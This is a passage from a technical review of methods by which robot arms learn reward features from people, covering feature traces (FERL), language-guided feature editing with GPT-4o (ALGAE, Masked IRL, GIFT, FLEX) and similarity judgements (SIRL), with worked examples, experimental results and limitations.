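The robot also rescales the network's outputs to run from 0 to 1, using the highest and lowest outputs over the training data. Otherwise a feature with outputs from 0 to 8 would affect the reward eight times as much as one with the same weight and outputs from 0 to 1. With a common scale, the weights reflect the features' relative importance.

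### Adding a feature during a task

In the online version of FERL, the robot stops and asks for traces when a push gives a β̂ below a threshold, which Bobu and colleagues set to 0.1 without much tuning. After training the network, the robot gives the new feature an initial weight of zero and reinterprets the original push.

Suppose the push bent the planned path away from the laptop, reducing total closeness, as measured by the new feature, from 1.5 to 0.25. With α = 0.2, the update rule for corrections gives a new weight of 0 − 0.2 × (0.25 − 1.5) = 0.25. The weight applies to a cost, so the robot now penalises closeness to the laptop. The same push may also have raised the arm a little, but the robot updates only the weight of the feature that changed most, which after teaching is the new one. The robot then returns the arm to where it was before the lesson and continues along a new path.

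One push may not be enough to change the route. In the earlier example, the detour's cost for tilt and movement was 2.4 higher than the direct route's. A laptop weight of 0.25 offsets only 0.25 × 1.25 = 0.31 of that difference, so the robot would still carry the cup over the laptop. It would take the detour only with a weight above 1.92, which requires eight such pushes or a larger α. After the first push, the person might reasonably conclude that her lesson had failed, even though the robot had learned the feature and only its weight was too small.

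### Teaching every feature from scratch

The offline version starts with an empty list of features. A designer or user teaches one feature at a time, each with its own traces, and then gives a few demonstrations. The robot learns the feature weights from these demonstrations by maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The largest of Bobu and colleagues' tests used up to 30 traces for three features, followed by three demonstrations.

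A push doesn't trigger the teaching here, so the person has to think of every relevant feature herself, as she would when writing a list by hand. Errors in the taught features can also add up. One feature taught by novices was accurate enough to improve a reward that otherwise used hand-written features, but three such features together gave no reliable advantage over a network that learned the reward directly from an expert's demonstrations.

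### Six features on a physical arm

Bobu and colleagues used features with known formulas to measure how well traces teach a feature. Someone familiar with the algorithm guided a seven-jointed arm through the traces.

| Feature | What it measures | How the traces ran | Traces recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | Height of the gripper above the table | From high up down to the table | 20 |
| Coffee | How far the cup is from upright | From upside down to upright | 20 |
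| Laptop | Horizontal closeness to the laptop, within 30 cm | From above the middle outwards | 20 |
| Moved laptop | The same, tested with the laptop in a new place | The same, with the laptop in several places | 40 |
| Proxemics | Closeness to the person, with a larger zone in front than at the sides | From right in front of the person outwards | 20 |
| Between objects | Closeness to two objects and to the gap between them | Several kinds, some with stated percentages | 40 |

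The researchers trained networks on different numbers of these traces, with ten random selections for each number. They compared every network with the true feature at 10,000 states spread over the arm's reach, many far from any trace. They measured error as the mean squared difference divided by that of an untrained network, so an error of 1 is no better than random.

The table and laptop features were accurate with only four traces. With ten traces, most of the learned features closely resembled the true ones. The clear exception was the between-objects feature, for which the network learned roughly where the objects were but not the finer differences between being above an object and being in the gap. Across all six features, errors were far below those of untrained networks (F(1,113) = 372.01, p < .0001). As the number of traces grew, errors fell (F(8,526) = 21.14, p < .0001) and the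 results depended less on which traces the robot received (p = .0072).

These results relied on help that a household robot would not have. The robot knew the objects' positions, and the researchers chose whether each network received positions or orientations. The full input had 27 position values for the seven joints and two objects, and nine values for the gripper's orientation. When a network received all 36, it often learned spurious correlations between them, and the learned proxemics and moved laptop features became much less accurate.

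Bobu and colleagues tried to automate the choice. The robot used half of the traces to briefly train one network on positions and another on orientations, then kept the kind of input that better predicted the order in the other half. This picked the right kind about 85% of the time. Automating the choice solved the problem on average but made results less consistent, because a wrong choice left the network without the information it needed. They suggest that the robot could ask the person instead. Most people can probably answer a question like "does it matter where the cup is, or how it is tilted?"

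Fewer inputs also helped with the hardest feature, "between objects." Its network learned the finer structure when it received only the positions of the gripper and the two objects, nine numbers in all.

### Twelve novices and a simulated arm

The researchers had planned to test novices on the real arm, but the pandemic forced them to use an online simulator in which people dragged the arm with a cursor. The 12 participants were aged 18 to 30, 11 were men, and all had a technical background. They watched a video, read a manual with examples of good and bad traces, and practised for ten minutes on a feature for distance from a person. The researchers then showed the participants a picture of what the robot had learned and explained how they could have taught it better.

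After that, each participant taught the table, laptop and proxemics features with ten traces each and no feedback. The researchers compared the results with 12 untrained networks per feature and 12 sets of ten expert traces from the same simulator. The novices' features were much more accurate than the untrained networks (p < .0001) and did not differ significantly from the experts' (p = .0964). With so few participants, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that novices teach as well as experts, and Bobu and colleagues don't claim that it does. They had also selected the expert sets to have errors similar to those on the physical arm, so the comparison is with a typical expert result rather than with everything an expert could do in the simulator.

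Participants generally felt that they knew which traces to give and that the robot had learned the right feature. There was weaker evidence that they found the method intuitive, with little effort or stress. Several blamed the difficulty of moving an arm in three dimensions with a mouse. Those who taught all three features better than average were more certain of their success even before seeing the results (p = .001). This suggests that a person's confidence may help a robot decide whether to ask for more traces.

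Before teaching each feature, participants in the study received a description and a picture of it. In a real home, a person who has just pushed the robot's arm away from something has to work out for herself what the feature is and which movements would express it. The study leaves out this step, which may be the hardest.

### Giving useful traces

The procedures Bobu and colleagues used, together with the way the losses work, lead to some practical advice.

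The end of a trace matters as much as its start, because the robot treats all the ends as equally acceptable. For proxemics, the true feature has the same value 30 centimetres to the person's side as 90 centimetres in front of them, so the traces in front have to be longer. If someone stops every trace after 30 centimetres, the robot learns a circular zone. If they stop traces early because recording is tedious, the learned zone will be too small.

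The traces should also vary, since a network learns little more from ten copies of the same trace than from one. For a laptop, it makes sense to start above the middle at two or three heights and move out in at least four directions, including over the edge nearest the person. If the laptop will move later, some traces should have it in other places, since a network trained with it in only one place may learn to avoid that part of the table rather than the laptop.

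A trace that starts in the wrong place also affects what the robot learns from the other traces. If one of ten traces starts at the laptop's edge instead of its middle, the robot tries to give the edge the same high feature value as the other nine starts. The person should either discard that trace or state the feature's value at its start as a percentage.

Keeping the arm moving also helps. If the robot records states at fixed intervals, a pause produces many nearly identical states, and the model is trained to separate them even though they have no real order.

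Four traces may be enough for a simple feature such as height, and ten are a reasonable default. Features that involve several objects or a moving object may need 20 or more. To check whether ten are enough, the robot can train on eight and test whether the learned feature's outputs decrease along the other two. If they don't, the robot needs more traces or different inputs. This test can't detect a habit that all ten traces share.

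Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could do some of this work. It could train several networks on the same traces, find states where the networks disagree, and ask the person to start the next trace there. They did not test this idea.

The starting states can also be hazardous, since a trace for the laptop begins with the cup right above it, and one for tilt begins with the cup upside down. The cup can be emptied first, but a knife or a hot pan is harder to make safe. In *Extended Reality System for Robotic Learning from Human Demonstration*, Ngui, McBeth and colleagues (2024) therefore had people give the traces to a virtual arm through a headset. People could drag the virtual gripper or turn individual joints, but on the physical arm used for comparison they could only push the gripper. For the laptop feature, a column above the laptop marked the area to avoid. The researchers repeated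 the table, laptop and proxemics tests and report results comparable to those from the physical arm.

### Where traces fail

#### Two things change at once

Suppose a person lowers the arm a little each time she moves it away from the laptop, because that feels natural. All ten traces begin 40 centimetres above the table and end at 10. Height then ranks all 1,900 ordered pairs correctly and is the same within each of the 90 equivalence pairs. The robot could learn "high above the table" instead of "close to the laptop" without any increase in the loss.

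More traces of the same kind would not help, but one different trace would. If she replaces one trace with one that starts at 10 centimetres and rises to 40 as it moves outwards, height gets all 190 of that trace's ordered pairs wrong, as well as the 18 equivalence pairs linking it to the other nine traces. Closeness to the laptop still fits every pair. She therefore has to notice what else tends to change when she moves the arm, and vary it on purpose.

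Sometimes the arm cannot separate the two explanations at all, as in the earlier example of a cup standing next to the laptop.

#### No steady way down

A feature may have no path along which it falls steadily from its highest to its lowest value. For example, wine glasses might stand in a ring with a small free space in the middle. Holding the cup in that space is better than holding it above a glass, but worse than keeping it away from the ring. Any sideways movement out of the middle first makes things worse. The person can give one trace from above a glass into the middle and say that it ends at 40%, then give another from above a glass to the outside, but she has to understand the method fairly well to think of this.

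Limits are hard to teach for a different reason. If the gripper must never cross the edge of the table, all positions on the table are equally good and all positions beyond it are equally bad. The true value changes only once along a trace across the edge, so many pairs of states have equal value, but the ordering loss pushes the learned value to fall at every step. Bobu and colleagues expect people to find such features cumbersome to teach.

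#### Nothing to move along

FERL learns features of a state and ignores actions. A person cannot teach the arm to slow down near the laptop by placing it in a series of positions, because the network's input does not include speed. Bobu and colleagues also mention features that are too abstract to teach this way, such as comfort. Someone may know that a motion makes her uncomfortable but be unable to say where the discomfort is greatest or how to move the arm so that the discomfort steadily decreases. For cases like these, the researchers suggest combining traces with other kinds of input.

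FERL has no step at which the robot or the person can reject a badly learned feature, so the robot adds every new feature to its list.

### Later uses and replacements

Ngui and colleagues made the most direct recent use of traces in their October 2026 work on scene edits. When a laptop was the only object on the table, FERL and their three new models all learned the laptop feature from robot traces, although one of the new models needed more traces. This is useful confirmation from a separate research group, but the researchers again provided the traces themselves.

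They also taught the feature by moving the laptop instead of the arm. Their most consistent model scores each object separately, based on its position relative to the gripper, and combines the scores into one feature. Moving the laptop ten centimetres to the left therefore changes the laptop's score as much as moving the gripper ten centimetres to the right, and the model can learn from either kind of trace. FERL's original network learned only small areas of high value directly above the laptop when it was trained on traces of the laptop moving.

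In Ngui and colleagues' third test, the robot had to learn to avoid the laptop when holding an open cup but not when holding a closed one. They gave ordinary traces with the open cup and an equal number of "no preference" traces with the closed cup. Training keeps the feature's value constant along a "no preference" trace. FERL learned the same feature for both cups because its input doesn't include whether a cup is open. Two models that represent the scene as a network of linked objects had almost no error with the closed cup, though in the other tests they marked too wide an area around the laptop. "No preference" traces might also suit the parts of a limit where the value is constant, such as the area inside the table's edge, but they did not test that.

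In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) replace the movement with questions. They show a person two states and ask in which one the robot better respects a named feature. The person can also answer "equivalent". If the feature is distance from the stove, the person might call two positions equivalent because the stove is off in both. The robot trains on the answers with the same comparison loss as FERL, and the "equivalent" answers work like the pairs of starts and ends.

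Each answer provides only one pair of states, while a trace of 20 states provides 190. But a question can compare a hot stove with a cold one, or a full mug with an empty one, and a person can't make those comparisons by moving the arm. In simulations, the method reached the same accuracy as the methods it was compared with after a tenth as many questions about overall preferences. In an in-person study, 12 people successfully taught the robot their own preferences. The method adjusts a feature that the robot already has, so if the robot has no stove feature, a person would still need traces or some other way to add one.

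People can also show the robot which objects matter before giving any examples. In *RECON* (2024), they attach small beacons to the relevant objects, which significantly reduced the number of demonstrations the robot needed. *CIVIL* (2025) also uses markers, but removes them from the recorded images so that the robot doesn't come to rely on them. Placing the markers for a coffee-making task took people under 15 seconds. A marker on the laptop could make traces more effective by showing which positions to leave out of the network's input, since leaving some out helped with the between-objects feature. However, the marker wouldn't show how far away the cup should stay.

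Traces also have to work with whatever the robot can perceive, and FERL's networks used known object positions rather than camera data. An older method, from *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* (Bobu, Paxton and colleagues, 2021), addresses this gap. A person teaches a concept such as "near" or "upright" in a simulator, where the exact positions and sizes of objects are available. The person either arranges the objects or labels arrangements that the robot proposes with a yes or no. The robot can propose random arrangements, ones it finds hardest to classify, or variations on arrangements that received the rarer answer. It can also ask whether an object's size matters and ignore size if it doesn't.

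The resulting small network then labels 80,000 simulated scenes, and a larger network learns the same concept from those labels and simulated depth-camera data, so the person never has to label the camera data. This should also work with a feature taught by traces, because the second stage needs only a function that can label simulated scenes. But any mistake in the small network's feature would carry over to the 80,000 labels, so it would be worth checking that feature before using it to label the scenes.

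## Adding, widening and removing features with language

A person could say, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop," instead of guiding the arm through a set of traces. The sentence names the laptop, which a demonstrated detour only implies. It also gives the reason for the detour, which suggests that the robot should protect a phone in the same way and may not need to detour when the cup is empty.

The sentence doesn't specify how far away the cup should stay, or how long a detour the robot should take to keep it there. Most language-based methods therefore use words to choose the features and learn the weights from demonstrations.

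### Turning a sentence into code

A robot can only use a feature it can compute, so a language model can write a short program to compute it. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), which describes a method called FLEX, includes the prompts for this step. GPT-4o receives the feature's name, a description of the scene, the layout of the numbers that describe the arm, and two example functions, one for distance from a book and one for the cup's orientation. The scene description lists each object's position and properties, such as "laptop", "rectangular", "metal" and "electronic" for the laptop.

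If GPT-4o follows the book example, the laptop feature at one moment is

φ = max(0, 0.4 − d)

where d is the horizontal distance in metres between the gripper and the laptop. The value is 0.4 directly above the laptop, 0.2 at 20 centimetres, and 0 from 40 centimetres outwards. The 40 centimetres come from the example in the prompt. With feature traces, the person would have set this distance herself by choosing where to stop.

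The program finds the laptop by looking up every object with the property "laptop". If that word is changed to "electronic", the same program also covers the phone. However, it averages over the matching objects, so devices out of range lower the feature's value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cup is right above the phone, which gives a value of 0.4, and the laptop is half a metre away, which gives 0. The electronics feature is then (0.4 + 0) / 2 = 0.2. With three more devices out of range, it is only 0.08, although the phone is in just as much danger. A robot that learned the feature's weight on a table with one device might therefore take too little care on a crowded desk. Adding the values, or using only the largest, would avoid this.

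### Removing what the task does not need

Early work in this line used language to discard irrelevant detail. *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) starts from a camera image and an instruction such as "bring me a fruit". One program outlines the objects in the image and another names them. GPT-4 then labels each object type and each colour as relevant to the instruction or not. The result is a mask in which the pixels of relevant objects are 1 and all others are 0. The robot learns to imitate demonstrations from these masks alone, without a reward function or the instruction.

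In 13 simulated scenarios with 29 types of object and 81 colours and textures, robots trained on the masks succeeded more often than robots that imitated from full images, at every number of demonstrations from 10 to 50. The researchers also asked 18 people to pick the relevant features for the same tasks. Picking them by hand took significantly longer than correcting a list that GPT-4 had filled in (p < .001).

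The simulator supplied perfect object outlines and names. On a real Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, most failures occurred because the camera software found an object but could not describe it properly. Peng and colleagues also note that some features, such as relative position, are hard to express as a selection of objects. A mask can keep the laptop in view, but it doesn't specify that the cup should stay away from the laptop.

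### Adding a feature when the current ones fail

A robot whose list lacks a laptop feature needs to add one. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, introduced a method for this called ALGAE. It repeats four steps:

1. The robot learns weights for its current features from the demonstrations, using maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and finds the trajectory that scores best.
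2. GPT-4o receives this trajectory, the person's demonstration, and a description of the task and scene. It names the one feature that best explains the difference.
3. GPT-4o writes code for the feature, and the robot adds it to the list and learns the weights again.
4. The robot compares its new best trajectory with the demonstration, and stops if they are close enough.

The person doesn't have to mention the feature. If the robot's path crosses the laptop and the person's goes around it, many features could explain the difference, and GPT-4o picks one that people commonly care about.

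The researchers tested the method on a simulated arm carrying a coffee cup, with one relevant feature missing in each test. In the table, a reward of 1 matches the best available trajectory and 0 matches the worst. The first number is for scenes with a new goal position, and the second is for scenes where the relevant object had moved.

| Missing feature | ALGAE | GPT-4o lists all features at once | GPT-4o also sets the weights | Raw state, no features |
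|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from laptop | 0.90 / 0.93 | 0.53 / 0.54 | 0.63 / 0.61 | 0.40 / 0.38 |
| Height above table | 0.68 / 0.65 | 0.51 / 0.45 | 0.48 / 0.56 | 0.37 / 0.31 |
| Cup orientation | 0.73 / 0.67 | 0.58 / 0.59 | 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.35 / 0.31 |
| Distance from person | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.50 | 0.67 / 0.53 | 0.39 / 0.44 |

Trajectories picked at random scored between 0.34 and 0.39, so learning from the raw state gave almost no benefit. ALGAE did far better than the alternatives on the laptop feature. On distance from the person, it did no better than GPT-4o setting the features and weights by itself, although Peng and colleagues write that ALGAE outperformed the comparisons on every feature. When GPT-4o wrote the whole feature list without seeing a failed trajectory, it tended to include many irrelevant ones. On a real Spot robot, for example, it produced features for the robot's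 position relative to every object in the scene.

In the simulations, the last step compared the two trajectories on the true features, which a robot in a home would not have access to. The results therefore show that GPT-4o can often name a missing feature, but they do not show that the robot can detect when its feature list is complete.

### Telling a neural network what to ignore

A neural network that learns a reward from raw readings has no list of features to edit, but an instruction can still indicate which readings it should ignore. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) describes the state with 19 numbers covering the gripper's position and orientation and the positions of the person, laptop and table. For each instruction, GPT-4o marks every number as relevant (m = 1) or irrelevant (m = 0). For "Stay away from the laptop", only the positions of the gripper and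 the laptop should be relevant.

During training, the method adds random noise to one irrelevant number at a time and penalises any change in the reward:

Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(s with noise on j) − r(s)|

The robot minimises this penalty, multiplied by a constant, together with the usual loss for fitting the demonstrations.

Setting the irrelevant numbers to zero would be simpler, but if GPT-4o wrongly marked the laptop's position as irrelevant, the network could not use that position at all. With the penalty, the network can still use it if doing so fits the demonstrations much better. In simulation, zeroing worked well with perfect masks and poorly with GPT-4o's masks, while the penalty worked with both. A network that received the instruction only as an extra input needed about 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to match the penalty method.

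People also leave things out of their instructions. If someone says only "Stay away", GPT-5 compares their demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and completes the sentence. Its suggestions included the correct completion 76.4% of the time. Before the instructions were completed, 53% of the numbers marked relevant were actually relevant, compared with 71% afterward. The mask kept slightly fewer of the relevant numbers, 88% instead of 91%, although Hwang and colleagues write in a caption that every measure improved. To train the reward, they used the completions from the most accurate of five rounds, so an ordinary round would probably give somewhat worse results.

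Another test of the method used 1,200 demonstrations that two experts gave on a real Franka arm. With GPT-4o's masks, the performance gap between the trajectories the robot chose and the best ones was 44.8% smaller than when language was only an extra input.

### Carrying a feature over to new objects

A robot with a laptop feature may still carry coffee over a phone. One proposal from 2023 was to copy the laptop feature to the phone if doing so explained why a person pushed the robot there. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) does not need a push. GPT-4o compares the person's demonstrations with shortest paths and summarises the intention behind the difference, for instance keeping liquids away from water-sensitive electronics. In a new scene, GPT-4o matches each object to a training object with the same role or labels it a distractor. If it matches the phone to the laptop, the robot uses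 the same reward and weights to score its path as though the laptop were where the phone is.

Tests of this method on four simulated tasks, with a pool of more than 50 unseen objects, measured how often the learned reward ranked the better of two trajectories higher. The method did 7% better than the next best on the two simpler tasks, which included carrying a mug, and 20% better on packing a backpack and storing things in a drawer. The alternatives matched objects by appearance, by description, or by asking GPT-4o without an inferred intention. When the training object was a paintbrush, matching by appearance or description favoured a toothbrush over modelling clay, which is wrong if the person is packing art supplies.

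The result depends on how broadly GPT-4o states the intention. "Avoid laptops" would leave the phone unprotected, and "avoid valuables" would extend the protection to a wallet. Amin and colleagues say that this breadth can vary unpredictably, and that the method cannot yet abstain when it is uncertain. They prove that the error in the reward is small if the matched objects are similar enough. But the proof uses the similarity that GPT-4o assigns, so it does not rule out a large error when GPT-4o makes a bad match.

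### FLEX: three edits from one correction

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* combines adding, widening and removing features in one method. The robot shows the best trajectory it can find, the person comments on it in her own words, and GPT-4o edits the feature list. The robot then relearns the weights from demonstrations.

Suppose the list contains the cup's orientation and closeness to a wooden bowl, the table also has a laptop and a phone on it, and the person says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop." FLEX applies its operations in a fixed order:

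- ADD: GPT-4o checks whether the list already covers the correction. It doesn't, so GPT-4o names a new feature, closeness to the laptop, and writes the code for it.
- GENERALIZE: GPT-4o states the purpose of the correction in one or two sentences, such as preventing liquid damage to devices. For each feature, it decides whether this purpose applies and whether a property from the scene description would express it better. The laptop feature becomes closeness to electronic objects. The new code replaces the old, so the list doesn't get longer.
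- MASK: GPT-4o considers each feature separately and answers 1 if the robot needs it to compute the reward and 0 if not. The bowl feature goes, and the orientation feature should stay, since a tilted cup can spill.

Even here, widening can rely on the wrong shared property. The laptop and the phone are both metal as well as electronic, but a robot that avoided metal objects would also avoid a spoon. GPT-4o is therefore instructed to use only a property that reflects the purpose of the correction.

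The order matters because each operation works on the results of the previous one. If GENERALIZE ran before ADD, the new laptop feature would stay narrow and the phone would be unprotected until another round of edits. If MASK ran before GENERALIZE, GPT-4o might remove a kettle feature as irrelevant to a correction about a stove, even though widening it to all hot objects would have made it relevant.

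#### Which features matter, but not how much

Write ℓ for the correction, Φᵏ for the robot's current list and Φ* for the person's own features. The method treats the correction as evidence about Φ*:

P(Φ* | Φᵏ, ℓ) ∝ P(ℓ | Φ*, Φᵏ) · P(Φ* | Φᵏ)

The last factor is uniform, so all lists are equally probable before the person speaks. FLEX approximates the most probable list with the one GPT-4o proposes, instead of calculating these probabilities.

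A person's words normally also depend on her weights and the robot's weights, but the formula leaves both out. It assumes that a correction indicates which features matter but not how much. This is reasonable for "Don't spill coffee on my laptop" when the robot has no laptop feature. But if the robot already has one and the person says, "Stay even further away from the laptop," the feature list is complete and only the weight is too small. FLEX can't infer the larger weight from that sentence, so she would have to give another demonstration, or the robot would need a method that also infers weights from language.

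#### Seven kinds of mismatch

The researchers first tested whether FLEX needs all three operations. In a simulated 9-by-9 grid, a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hot appliances, with a fridge as an irrelevant object. A second version used dangerous terrain. Each scenario started with a faulty feature list and a correction such as "Don't burn yourself on the stove", and the weights were inferred from simulated expert demonstrations. The table gives the average reward on the same 0-to-1 scale.

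| Edits needed | FLEX | Add only (ALGAE) | Mask only | One open request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalise | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalise | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Mask and generalise | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

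The mask-only method uses GPT-4o to generate an exhaustive list of features, then removes those the correction makes irrelevant. "One open request" uses GPT-4o to generate the whole updated list at once. Its results were erratic. It did worst when it only had to add a feature, and almost perfectly when it had to add one and remove another. This suggests dividing the work into separate decisions helps, even when the same language model makes all of them.

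The researchers built the scenarios around the three operations, so the table doesn't show how often people's real corrections need each one. In the kitchen version, three of the scenarios begin with the same list (goal and fridge) and the same sentence but have different expected edits. The right edit must depend on something besides the sentence and the list, such as which objects are in the scene.

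The researchers also ran each operation by itself 105 times. ADD failed to produce the expected edit in 8.6% of trials, GENERALIZE in 5.7% and MASK in 3.8%. These rates are for GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, which FLEX used throughout.

#### Five corrections in a row

A household robot receives corrections over time, and an edit that works today may cause trouble when the table changes. The researchers therefore designed sequences of five scenes for a simulated Franka arm. In the coffee sequence, the person's actual preference is to keep coffee away from all electronic devices:

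1. Only a bowl is on the table. The person wrongly thinks it matters and says, "Go near the bowl." The robot adds a bowl feature.
2. A laptop appears, and she says, "Don't spill on my laptop." The robot adds a laptop feature.
3. The bowl overlaps with the laptop, so one feature pulls the cup in and the other pushes it away. She says, "Wait, ignore the bowl now," and the robot removes the bowl feature.
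4. A phone overlaps with the laptop. The cup stays away from both, and she says, "Good, don't spill on my laptop." The list doesn't change, although nothing on it mentions phones.
5. The laptop is gone, and the robot carries the cup over the phone. She says, "Don't spill on my phone too," and the robot widens the laptop feature to electronics.

In the other two sequences, the arm carries a lit candle near flammable objects or a bowling ball near fragile ones. After each correction, the researchers tested the current feature list on all five scenes, including those still to come. On average, FLEX learned the true reward after one or two corrections and kept performing well. This implies it had usually widened the laptop feature before the phone was the only device on the table. The other methods needed more corrections, and their results got worse as corrections accumulated.

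#### Twelve people and a simulated arm

In the user study, 12 people, five of them new to robots, typed their own corrections. Each participant used FLEX, the add-only method and the mask-only method, each on a different task and with five corrections. For each task, the researchers gave everyone the same preference to teach, instead of letting them teach their own, and showed them the motion it should produce next to the robot's current one.

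Participants watched the motions in simulation because some comparison methods made the arm move too erratically for the researchers to consider a physical test safe. After each block, participants rated the method on seven-point scales.

| Rating | FLEX against add only | FLEX against mask only |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of intent | Higher, p = .006 | Higher, p = .031 |
| Task performance | Higher, p = .035 | No significant difference |
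| Avoiding unintended changes | Higher, p = .047 | Not significant, p = .074 |
| Ease of use | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Collaboration | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The researchers later combined the typed corrections with demonstrations that experts had recorded on a physical Franka arm. FLEX had learned the intended reward by the end of the sequences, which shows that it can handle ordinary people's wording. But nobody has yet used FLEX to correct a physical robot and watched it respond.

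### Where language falls short

#### Unusual preferences

The FLEX experiments use only preferences that most people share. The researchers list personal or counterintuitive preferences as a limitation, because the method relies on GPT-4o's general knowledge of what people want. Suppose a person wants the coffee kept away from the wooden bowl because it contains her sourdough starter. If she says so, ADD can create the feature. But GENERALIZE might extend it to all dishware, including the saucer on which the cup should stand. MASK runs after every correction, so when she later gives one about the laptop, GPT-4o may classify the bowl as irrelevant and remove its feature. The prompt includes her earlier corrections, which should make removal less likely.

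A robot can also ask about preferences it cannot guess. In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024), the robot looks for pairs of demonstrations that differ in ways the instruction doesn't explain. For example, someone throwing away a can might walk straight across a shirt on the floor but go round a drill. GPT-4 suggests possible reasons for the difference and gives each a probability. The robot adopts the most probable reason, unless the probabilities are too evenly spread, in which case it asks the person.

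The researchers tested this with 12 people on preferences such as a favourite food. Simulated robots that learned from the answers did significantly better than robots that relied on the instruction alone. Participants also found describing a preference less frustrating and less effortful than editing a feature list (p < .001 for both). The method's weakness is that the robot asks only when GPT-4 is uncertain. If the person avoided the drill because it belongs to her neighbour, GPT-4 might be confident that she avoids electronics, and the robot would not ask. It would be safer to let her check every proposed edit before the robot applies it, much as participants in the 2024 mask study corrected GPT-4's list.

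#### Features that are hard to put into words

The instruction "Don't come so close to me" identifies a feature but doesn't specify its shape. The speaker may want more room in front than at the sides, as in the trace experiments, but a program based on the book example would produce a circular zone. The robot could learn from a sentence that the person is the relevant object, then learn the shape of the zone from a few traces.

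Speed, force and the behaviour of soft objects are harder to handle. FLEX's experiments cover slow movements with rigid objects, and its researchers expect that fast tasks or soft materials may need other kinds of input. The scene description also limits what GENERALIZE can do. Widening the laptop feature to "electronic" objects won't protect the phone if the camera software describes it as a black rectangle.

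#### Code that computes the wrong thing

A program can run without errors and still measure the wrong quantity. In FLEX's arm experiments, the gripper's horizontal position occupies two places in a long list of numbers, and a program that read the neighbouring places would measure something else. A reversed sign does less harm, because learning the weights from demonstrations can correct for it. FLEX's example for the grid world increases with distance, while its example for the arm increases with closeness, and the learned weights can accommodate either direction.

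The error rates for FLEX's operations combine unnecessary edits, omitted edits and wrong features, so they can't be used to work out how often the code was at fault. Testing the function at a few positions where the correct value is known would catch many coding mistakes. It should return 0.4 when the cup is above the laptop, 0.2 when the cup is 20 centimetres to the side, and 0 when it is 60 centimetres to the side. If somebody moves the laptop, the function should return the same values at the same distances from its new position. Moving the bowl should not change them.

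#### Features that accumulate

A method that only adds features ends up with a separate one for each device and each passing remark, and a few demonstrations cannot determine all of their weights. FLEX limits this by widening existing features and removing irrelevant ones, but it has only been tested on sequences of five corrections. Assuming independent errors, a rough calculation from the three error rates suggests that about one correction in six would lead to at least one wrong edit, as would about 60% of five-correction sequences.

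FLEX's rewards still stayed high in the experiments. One likely reason is that an unnecessary feature does little harm if the robot learns a weight near zero for it from the demonstrations. Wrongly removing a feature, as MASK can, is more serious because the robot can't give that feature any weight until the person notices the problem and makes another correction.

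## Learning features from similarity judgements and comparisons

A person has to know what a missing feature is to give feature traces or describe it in words. Sometimes she only notices that two ways of handing her a cup feel alike and a third feels different, and can't name the difference or demonstrate it by moving the robot's arm. The methods below require only such judgements, and train a neural network to learn features that fit them.

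### Picking the two most similar trajectories

In *SIRL* (similarity-based implicit representation learning; Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a person watches three trajectories and picks the two that are most alike. The idea is that two behaviours seem similar to her when all the features that matter to her are similar, even if the robot arm moved quite differently, and seem different when even one of those features differs. The question is relative because people are better at comparing trajectories than at deciding whether two of them are similar enough to count as "similar".

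A network turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, which had six numbers in the experiments. The distance d between two trajectories is the squared straight-line distance between their embeddings. If the person picks A and B and leaves out C, the loss is

max(d(A,B) − d(A,C) + α, 0) + max(d(A,B) − d(B,C) + α, 0)

The loss is zero only if A and B are closer to each other than either is to C, by at least the margin α. It has two terms because the person doesn't say which of A and B is the reference.

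Suppose path A passes the laptop at a safe distance on the left, B passes it at a safe distance on the right, and C goes left like A but cuts across the keyboard. For illustration, suppose an untrained network gives d(A,B) = 0.9, d(A,C) = 0.4 and d(B,C) = 1.2, with A and C closest because they look alike. With α = 1, the two terms are 0.9 − 0.4 + 1 = 1.5 and 0.9 − 1.2 + 1 = 0.7, so the loss is 2.2. If training changes the distances to 0.2, 1.5 and 1.8, both terms are zero and this triplet no longer affects training.

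Because the embedding doesn't indicate which behaviour is better, the robot also shows the person pairs of trajectories, asks which one they prefer, and trains a second network on the answers, with the embedding as its input. Two people who want opposite things can therefore share an embedding. For example, one may want the mug far from the laptop in case it spills, while the other may want it close to keep the rest of the table clear.

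#### Simulated answers

The researchers tested SIRL on a small grid and on a simulated seven-jointed arm. Each of the arm's trajectories consisted of 2,037 numbers, but the simulated person cared about only four features: height above the table, cup orientation, and distance from the laptop and from a person. The alternatives were:

- a network that learned to compress and reconstruct trajectories without any human input
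- networks trained on the preferences of 10 or 50 simulated people, who shared the same total number of questions
- a network trained on the preferences of one simulated person who weighed all features equally
- an untrained network with random weights

The researchers varied the number of similarity questions from 100 to 1,000. After 100 questions about the arm, SIRL without pre-training was no better than the untrained network. With more questions, its embedding predicted the four true features better than all the alternatives did, and the robot also learned 20 new rewards better with it.

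Surprisingly, the untrained network often beat the ones trained on preferences. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the trained networks had learned features that only coincided with the preferences in the training data, which is worse than starting with no bias. This fits the argument in the 2024 review by Bobu and colleagues that robots need explicit training in what people care about as well as training on the task.

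#### Ten people

In the user study, ten people aged 20 to 28, most with a technical background, each answered 100 similarity questions about the simulated arm. The researchers trained one shared embedding on all 1,000 answers. Then they gave each participant a scenario, such as smoke in the kitchen that meant the arm had to carry the mug high, and asked 100 preference questions about it.

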